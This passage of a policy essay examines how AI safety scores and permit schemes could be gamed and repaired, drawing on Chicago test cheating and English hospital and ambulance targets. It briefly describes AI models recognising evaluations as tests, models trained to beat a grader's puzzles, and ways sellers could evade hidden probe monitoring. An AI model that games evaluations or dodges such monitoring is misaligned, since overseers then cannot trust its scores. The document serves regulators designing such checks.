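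The Future of Life Institute hopes that making companies easy to compare will create "reputational pressure". This seems to work best when customers care about the result. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on someone else's model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid ranking very low but gain little from ranking high. This pressure may therefore bring some low scorers up to the average without giving the leaders a reason to improve. It has had little effect on xAI, which failed the July index and came joint last for transparency.

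An index can also be useful without an overall score. Stelling and colleagues give reasons and suggest improvements for every company on every criterion. If a company says a safeguard is impractical, a regulator can point to a competitor that has promised it.

### If money or permits depended on the score

If a regulator used the July index to decide how many permits each company needed, the cheapest improvements would be in information sharing, because all six domains count equally. If xAI raised its grade there from D to B, which it could do without making any model safer, its overall score would rise from 0.65 to 0.98 and it would move from seventh place to fifth.

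Small differences in score would also cost companies money. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, a gap that one reviewer could reverse. A company that lost money over such a gap would want to know how each expert had graded it and why, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A regulator would probably have to replace the experts' discretion with fixed weights and published reasons. Companies could then challenge the results, but they would also know exactly which points were easiest to earn, and they would lobby over every weight.

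Companies would also have to answer the survey. Counting missing answers as zero would make them reply, but it would also give them more reason to exaggerate. The Future of Life Institute can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. That assumption may be acceptable for a public scorecard, but it would be a poor basis for issuing permits.

A reward for strong promises could also conflict with the incentives the law creates. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own safety framework, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write "may" where SaferAI's criteria would reward "will". If permits also depended on the wording, a company would weigh the value of the permits against the likely fines. The stronger promise would be useful only if somebody enforced it.

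A regulator using an index could use the overall ranking only to inform the public and set a minimum score for each domain. It could base any payment on the few indicators that inspectors can check, with weights that the scored companies can't negotiate.

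## Detecting gaming and repairing the measure

Gaming often leaves traces in the numbers, which can help an inspector decide which results to check. Results may cluster just on the passing side of a threshold, scores may rise while related outcomes stay the same, or gains may vanish on a fresh test. All of these can happen innocently, so a regulator needs to know how often they would occur without cheating. Two economists worked out this rate for Chicago's schools.

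### Teachers who changed the answers

From 1996, Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its students reached the national norm in reading. Students in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a year. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) looked for teachers and administrators who had altered answer sheets. The data covered every answer that students in grades 3 to 7 gave on a yearly multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000.

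Researchers trying to detect teachers who changed students' test answers looked for classrooms where scores jumped one year and then rose very little, or fell, when the same students took the next year's test. Changing answers doesn't teach students anything extra, so the gain shouldn't last. The researchers also looked for strange patterns in the answers. In one classroom, more than half the students gave the same answers to nine consecutive hard questions near the end of the test. Other warning signs were answers that matched unusually well across a whole class, and students who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

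An honest classroom can have suspicious scores or suspicious answers by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted the classrooms with both and subtracted the number they would expect without cheating. Suppose that 5 percent of honest classrooms have suspicious scores, 5 percent have suspicious answers, and the two are unrelated. Among 1,000 honest classrooms, you would expect 2.5 to have both. If 14 classrooms in an actual group of 1,000 have both, about 11.5 of them probably cheated. Each of the 14 then has about an 82 percent chance of having cheated, though the calculation doesn't show which ones did. The real calculation also allowed for a weak link between the two signs in honest classrooms.

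Using this method, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year. To see how much the method missed, they altered some answers themselves. When they corrected six scattered answers for half of a class, the method caught just over a third of the cases. When they gave classes an equally large gain that looked honest, it wrongly flagged fewer than 3 percent of them.

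Jacob and Levitt (2002) report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* that the head of Chicago's schools let them choose about 120 classrooms to retest that spring to check their suspicions. Central office staff gave a different version of the test three to four weeks after the original and guarded the answer sheets. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms suspected of cheating. Classrooms with large gains but normal answer patterns kept almost all of their gains, as did classrooms picked at random. The city opened investigations into 29 classrooms.

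A regulator could look for cheating on its honesty audit if it kept each model's answer to every question, not only the total score. It would also need to retest the models it suspected alongside some high scorers it didn't. Lucky scores tend to fall on a retest even when no one cheated, so the regulator might otherwise mistake this drop for cheating.

### Hospitals under pressure

In 2001 the English health service began to give each hospital a public rating of zero to three stars, based largely on a few key targets. Managers of hospitals with no stars could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror" and find that it seemed to work. The share of emergency department patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming. By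 March 2003 almost nobody on the waiting list for planned hospital treatment in England had been waiting over a year, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

Hospitals also gamed the targets. Some cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while officials were measuring waiting times. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until the emergency department could see them within four hours. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

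A patient survey also cast doubt on the official figures. In 2004–05 those figures showed 96 percent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had. The survey figure had been 69 percent two years earlier, so part of the improvement was probably real. Nobody knows how much, because the data were never systematically audited. Auditors who spot-checked 41 hospital organisations found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

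The ambulance service had a simpler target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 3 of 32 English services met it in 2000–01, before star ratings covered them, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales and Scotland had the same target without the public ratings, and their ambulances reached fewer than 60 percent of these calls in time. But English crews got no faster at reaching less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target.

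Inspectors plotted the response times for each service. Without tampering, the number of calls should fall fairly smoothly as the times get longer, but at about a third of the services it didn't. In the most obvious cases the number spiked at eight minutes, which suggested that staff had changed slower times to eight minutes or less. The inspectors used the number of responses at each point between seven and eight minutes to predict the number between eight and nine, then compared the prediction with the records.

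They estimated that the most dramatic changes had improved a service's figures by at most 6 percent, compared with reported improvements of up to 20 percent. But the estimate doesn't include all the gaming. Services disagreed about when to start the clock, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening varied fivefold.

### Training runs that stop just short of a threshold

A regulator could use the inspectors' method on training runs. Suppose developers need permits for any run of 10^26 operations or more, and over several years they report 104 runs of around that size. These numbers are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, the counts for the four size groups farthest from the threshold lie exactly on a straight line. That line gives the expected counts for the two middle groups.

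| Size of run (in units of 10^26 operations) | Runs expected | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 18 | 31 |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 16 | 5 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 14 | 14 |
| 1.2 to 1.3 | 12 | 12 |

Developers reported 31 runs just below the threshold, 13 more than expected, and five just above it, 11 fewer than expected. If the line is right, chance alone would produce a count that high below the threshold about once in 300 tries, and a count that low above it about once in 700. The threshold therefore probably changed what developers did or reported for about a dozen runs.

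That isn't proof of cheating. A developer that planned a run of 1.05 units and cut it to 0.99 has obeyed the rule. Another may have split one large job into two, or reported less computing than it used. The regulator could check the 31 runs against electricity bills and computing logs, and look for runs that continued training a model from an earlier one. It should also repeat the test at sizes where nothing depends on the result, because rounding can produce spikes too. One ambulance service's records had a spike at every whole minute because staff rounded the times.

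The test also needs many cases. With a tenth as many runs, the regulator would expect about two just below the threshold. If it saw three, chance alone would produce a count at least that high more than a quarter of the time. A few leading developers won't produce a hundred runs near one threshold, and many of their best models now fall well below 10^26 operations. The test is better suited to data with thousands of cases, such as the individual jobs in a company's computing log.

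Developers can also learn to avoid the piling-up test. Bevan and Hood cite Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A later analysis showed that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. But they think Shipman would probably have kept the number of deaths low enough to avoid setting off the monitoring if he had known about it. A developer that knew about the piling-up test could likewise report runs of 0.84 and 0.91 units instead of 0.99. A regulator can announce that it looks for such patterns without publishing exactly how.

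### New questions and hidden checks

If developers have learned a test, the obvious repair is to write a new one. *The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026) designs a market around tests that are new every time. The market sells AI output by the kilobyte, measured after a standard program has compressed it, so repetitive padding earns the seller very little. An independent grader rates the quality. The best public model gets Grade-100, weaker ones might get 97 or 85, and the grades move as the best models improve. A customer could order a thousand kilobytes of Grade-97 output without caring which model produced it.

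The grader uses a program that invents small programming languages, software tools or systems of rules from a secret random number. The questions are generated only at the moment of the test, so nobody can leak them beforehand. The grader also sets each task in two versions, one that a model may have seen in training and one that is unfamiliar but just as hard for a person. A model that scores 85 percent on the familiar tasks and 82 percent on the unfamiliar ones has real skill, while one that scores 90 and 40 has mostly memorised.

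A seller could still pass the test and then quietly switch to a cheaper model. To catch this, the grader mixes questions with known answers into customer traffic at a rate of 0.05 percent. A seller that handles a million requests a day would get 500 of these probes. If its accuracy dropped from 90 to 85 percent, the grader would expect 425 correct answers instead of 450, a bigger fall than chance would normally cause. Rare failures are harder to catch. If one answer in 10,000 was dangerous, a day of probes would have a 5 percent chance of including one, and a month would have a 78 percent chance. A seller with 10,000 requests a day would get only five probes a day.

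Sarantinos gives each model a pass or a fail on safety instead of a grade, because bad answers usually come to light eventually but a dangerous flaw may not. The grader publishes what it tested, what it found, and how likely it was to detect a problem. A careful seller can't sell surplus safety to a careless one, but it also gains nothing by doing better than a pass.

The design comes with no test data, and Sarantinos is affiliated with Veltisto, a company developing a commercial version. The weakest claim made for the design is that sellers can't learn to recognise the probes. Even a new question can look like a test. Few customers ask about a programming language nobody has heard of, so a seller could send any question that odd to its best model. Developers could also train their models on similar puzzles until the models did better on the grader's questions than on real work.

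Puzzles with definite answers also don't cover tasks like writing a legal memo. For these, Sarantinos would train another AI model to judge the answers, and developers could learn to tailor answers to what that model scores highly. Sellers can't pay for grades, but the grader buys their output and resells it at a markup, so failing a popular seller could cost the grader business. An AI company could even run its own grader, with competing graders as the main check. Assigning the graders, as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors, would be safer.

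New questions also don't stop people from changing the results afterwards. In Chicago, cheating was not significantly more common in years when the schools reused an old version of the test, perhaps because teachers who change students' answers after the test don't need to know the questions in advance.

### Random audits and second measures

Bevan and Hood propose making monitoring harder to predict. They point out that drivers may know where the speed cameras are but not which ones are switched on. But rare audits need large penalties. If a false report earns a developer $1 million and the regulator audits 5 percent of reports, the fine has to exceed $20 million to make lying unprofitable. If auditors spot only half of the false reports they examine, the fine has to exceed $40 million. Regulators often don't punish people that severely. For example, Chicago hardly ever disciplined teachers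 for cheating.

The regulator can deter gaming with smaller fines if it audits suspicious results more often. It should still audit some results at random, to catch gaming methods it hasn't thought of and to learn how common gaming is among developers it has no reason to suspect.

A second measure can help people spot possible gaming of the first. Bevan and Hamblin suggest recording how often ambulance crews restart a patient's heart, as well as how fast they arrive. If response times improve but crews don't restart hearts more often, someone should find out why. A regulator could check honesty scores against a sample of real conversations in the same way.

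Comparing several measures can detect gaming only if they fail for different reasons. Five laboratory tests will all be falsely reassuring if a model recognises all five as tests. Paying for every measure would give developers a reason to train for every one, so it is better to pay for one and use the others only to start an investigation, much as a trial of the measure keeps one score hidden.

### Discounts and expiry dates

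A regulator that finds that some credits are false could reduce the value of all of them. If retests show that 60 percent of the credited improvement is real, each credit would count as 0.6. This would make the total correct on average without requiring the regulator to prove who cheated.

Discounting every developer's credits at the same rate to account for gaming can drive out honest sellers. Suppose a full unit of safety is worth $1 to buyers, and an honest developer spends 80 cents to earn a credit, while one that games the test spends 10 cents. If the discount lowers the price of a credit to 60 cents, honest developers stop selling and those gaming the test continue. Soon every credit is false and the correct discount is 100 percent. A separate discount for each developer, based on its own retests, would avoid this. The regulator could also hold back part of each payment until a retest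 confirmed the gain, although small developers might struggle to wait for the money.

Changing the value of credits after people have bought them will also cause arguments, and perhaps lawsuits. An expiry date avoids some of these because everyone knows about it from the start. It also suits AI because companies retrain and replace their models every few months, so a credit issued for a model in January is little evidence of how safe its successor is in December.

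Short expiry periods also create problems. Developers would have to pay for more tests, and might rush to use their permits in the last weeks before they expire. They would also have less reason to start safety research that takes three years if the credits it earned lasted only six months. The credit could therefore expire when the developer substantially changes the model, or on a fixed date if no such change happens first.

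### Weaker rewards and liability for harm

Paying less should reduce gaming that is caused by money, but the evidence suggests that this has limits. The most serious threat to Chicago elementary schools on probation was having their staff replaced, and this had never happened. Yet in classrooms well below average, the probation policy raised the cheating rate on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points, from a typical rate of 1.1 percent. Weak pressure can also fail to improve anything. When the Welsh ambulance service missed its 75 percent target, the government lowered the target to 65 percent and later to 60, and the service missed those too.

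Bevan and Hamblin conclude that people probably won't take a measure seriously if they have no incentive to game it, so the design has to include protection against gaming. Changing the shape of a reward may help more than shrinking it. Jacob and Levitt warn about rules with a sharp cutoff, where a tiny difference in score decides the outcome. A permit requirement that rose gradually between 0.5 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations would leave a developer little to gain from reporting 0.99 instead of 1.01. But it would give every developer in that range a small reason to understate its computing, and it would remove the threshold that the piling-up test relies on.

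Liability avoids the proxy. If a developer has to pay for the harm its model causes, training the model to pass an audit won't reduce the bill. But as with other lawsuits, victims have to trace the harm to the developer, and the developer has to be able to pay, though catastrophe bonds might cover part of the cost. Liability also gives companies a reason to hide accidents. It is more useful alongside a safety unit than instead of one. For example, a developer that sold credits based on false data could have to refund the buyers and pay for a share of any harm that followed.

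### Whether a measure can be mended

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, think repairs like these miss the larger problem. They see tests as part of the same competitive system as the models, with training shaping models to do whatever the tests reward. In their view, a regulator that only replaces each test that stops working will always be catching up. They think it should also ask what the failure reveals about its own assumptions, a practice they call double loop learning, after the management theorist Chris Argyris.

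Suppose honesty scores reach 95 while users report as many lies as before. The ordinary response would be to replace the questions. Gasser and colleagues would also ask why the regulator believed a laboratory score could represent honesty in use, who gained from that belief, and whether anyone could have challenged it. They want a permanent body whose main job is to check whether measures still work, several evaluators with different incentives, and tests that expire unless someone shows they are still valid. Warning signs would include a sudden rush of near-perfect scores and a shrinking gap between the best models.

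Bevan and Hood are more hopeful about repair. They accept that targets will always attract some gaming, but argue that better audits and less predictable monitoring could reduce it. They also argue that the alternatives to targets have serious problems.

Later events in the ambulance service support both views. Inspectors had identified the altered response times by 2003, and named the Wiltshire service as one of the worst offenders. Control room staff there changed the times of nearly 700 more calls between April 2005 and July 2006. A national review in 2005 changed when the clock started but proposed nothing to counter gaming. Everyone who needed to know about the flaw could have known, so better detection wasn't enough, as Gasser and colleagues would predict. But nobody had seriously tried the audits that Bevan and Hood recommended, so the case doesn't show that repair fails.

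Gasser and colleagues go too far when they say that all measures decay under enough pressure. American power companies had strong financial reasons to understate their sulphur emissions, yet the monitors in their chimneys kept working for decades. The claim is much more convincing for tests that an AI system can learn. Even then, a regulator can keep up if a test lasts 18 months and a new one takes six months to build. But the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments needed only two days to raise a score. If developers can exhaust a test that quickly, the regulator has to change the kind of evidence it uses, for instance by paying for results in real use.

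The approach Gasser and colleagues propose also fits awkwardly with trading. They prefer specifying how people make decisions to setting a numerical target, and they want reviewers to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. Those are good questions, but the answers can't be traded. Traders need a definition that stays fixed for at least the life of a credit. The body that checks the measures would also need oversight, and Gasser and colleagues admit that today's institutions can't do this work.

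Their idea that tests should lapse by default is easier to adopt, and it deals with a problem that Bevan and Hood suspected in the English health service. A government that wants to report success may avoid looking for evidence of gaming. If the test expires automatically, the government has to look for proof that it still works.

### When to withdraw a unit

Some gaming is not a sufficient reason to scrap a unit. Ambulances in England probably did reach many patients sooner, despite the altered records. A regulator should withdraw a unit, or let it lapse, under any of these conditions:

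- Models with higher scores do more harm in use than models with lower scores. No discount can fix this, so the regulator should stop issuing the unit at once.
- After an attempted repair, less than half of the credited improvement survives on fresh tests, twice in a row. The exact fraction is a matter of judgement, but the regulator should choose one in advance.
- Damage to work that the unit doesn't count outweighs the improvement in what it does count, as may have happened at the eye clinic.
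- Independent checkers lose access to the evidence behind the scores.
- Developers learn each new test faster than the regulator can replace it.

The regulator should publish these conditions before it issues the first unit, because once people hold units they will have a reason to oppose them. The contract should also specify what holders receive if the regulator withdraws a unit early. Full compensation would make withdrawal so expensive that the regulator might avoid it. Without any compensation, buyers would be wary from the start, and perhaps more careful about what they bought.

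When a unit is withdrawn, something also has to replace it the next day. Under a risk-weighted permit scheme, every developer could return to a weight of 1.0. A developer whose weight had been 0.5 would then need twice as many permits for the same computing. This could happen in the middle of a training run, so the rules should specify whether the developer has to stop the run.

Withdrawal can also happen in stages. The regulator could first stop developers from using credits to justify extra danger, while continuing to publish the scores and investigate. For a unit that covers common, limited harms, the regulator could reasonably wait for firm evidence before taking that step. But if a unit lets a developer train a model that might cause a catastrophe, the regulator should suspend the unit on reasonable suspicion and require the developer to show that the measure still works.
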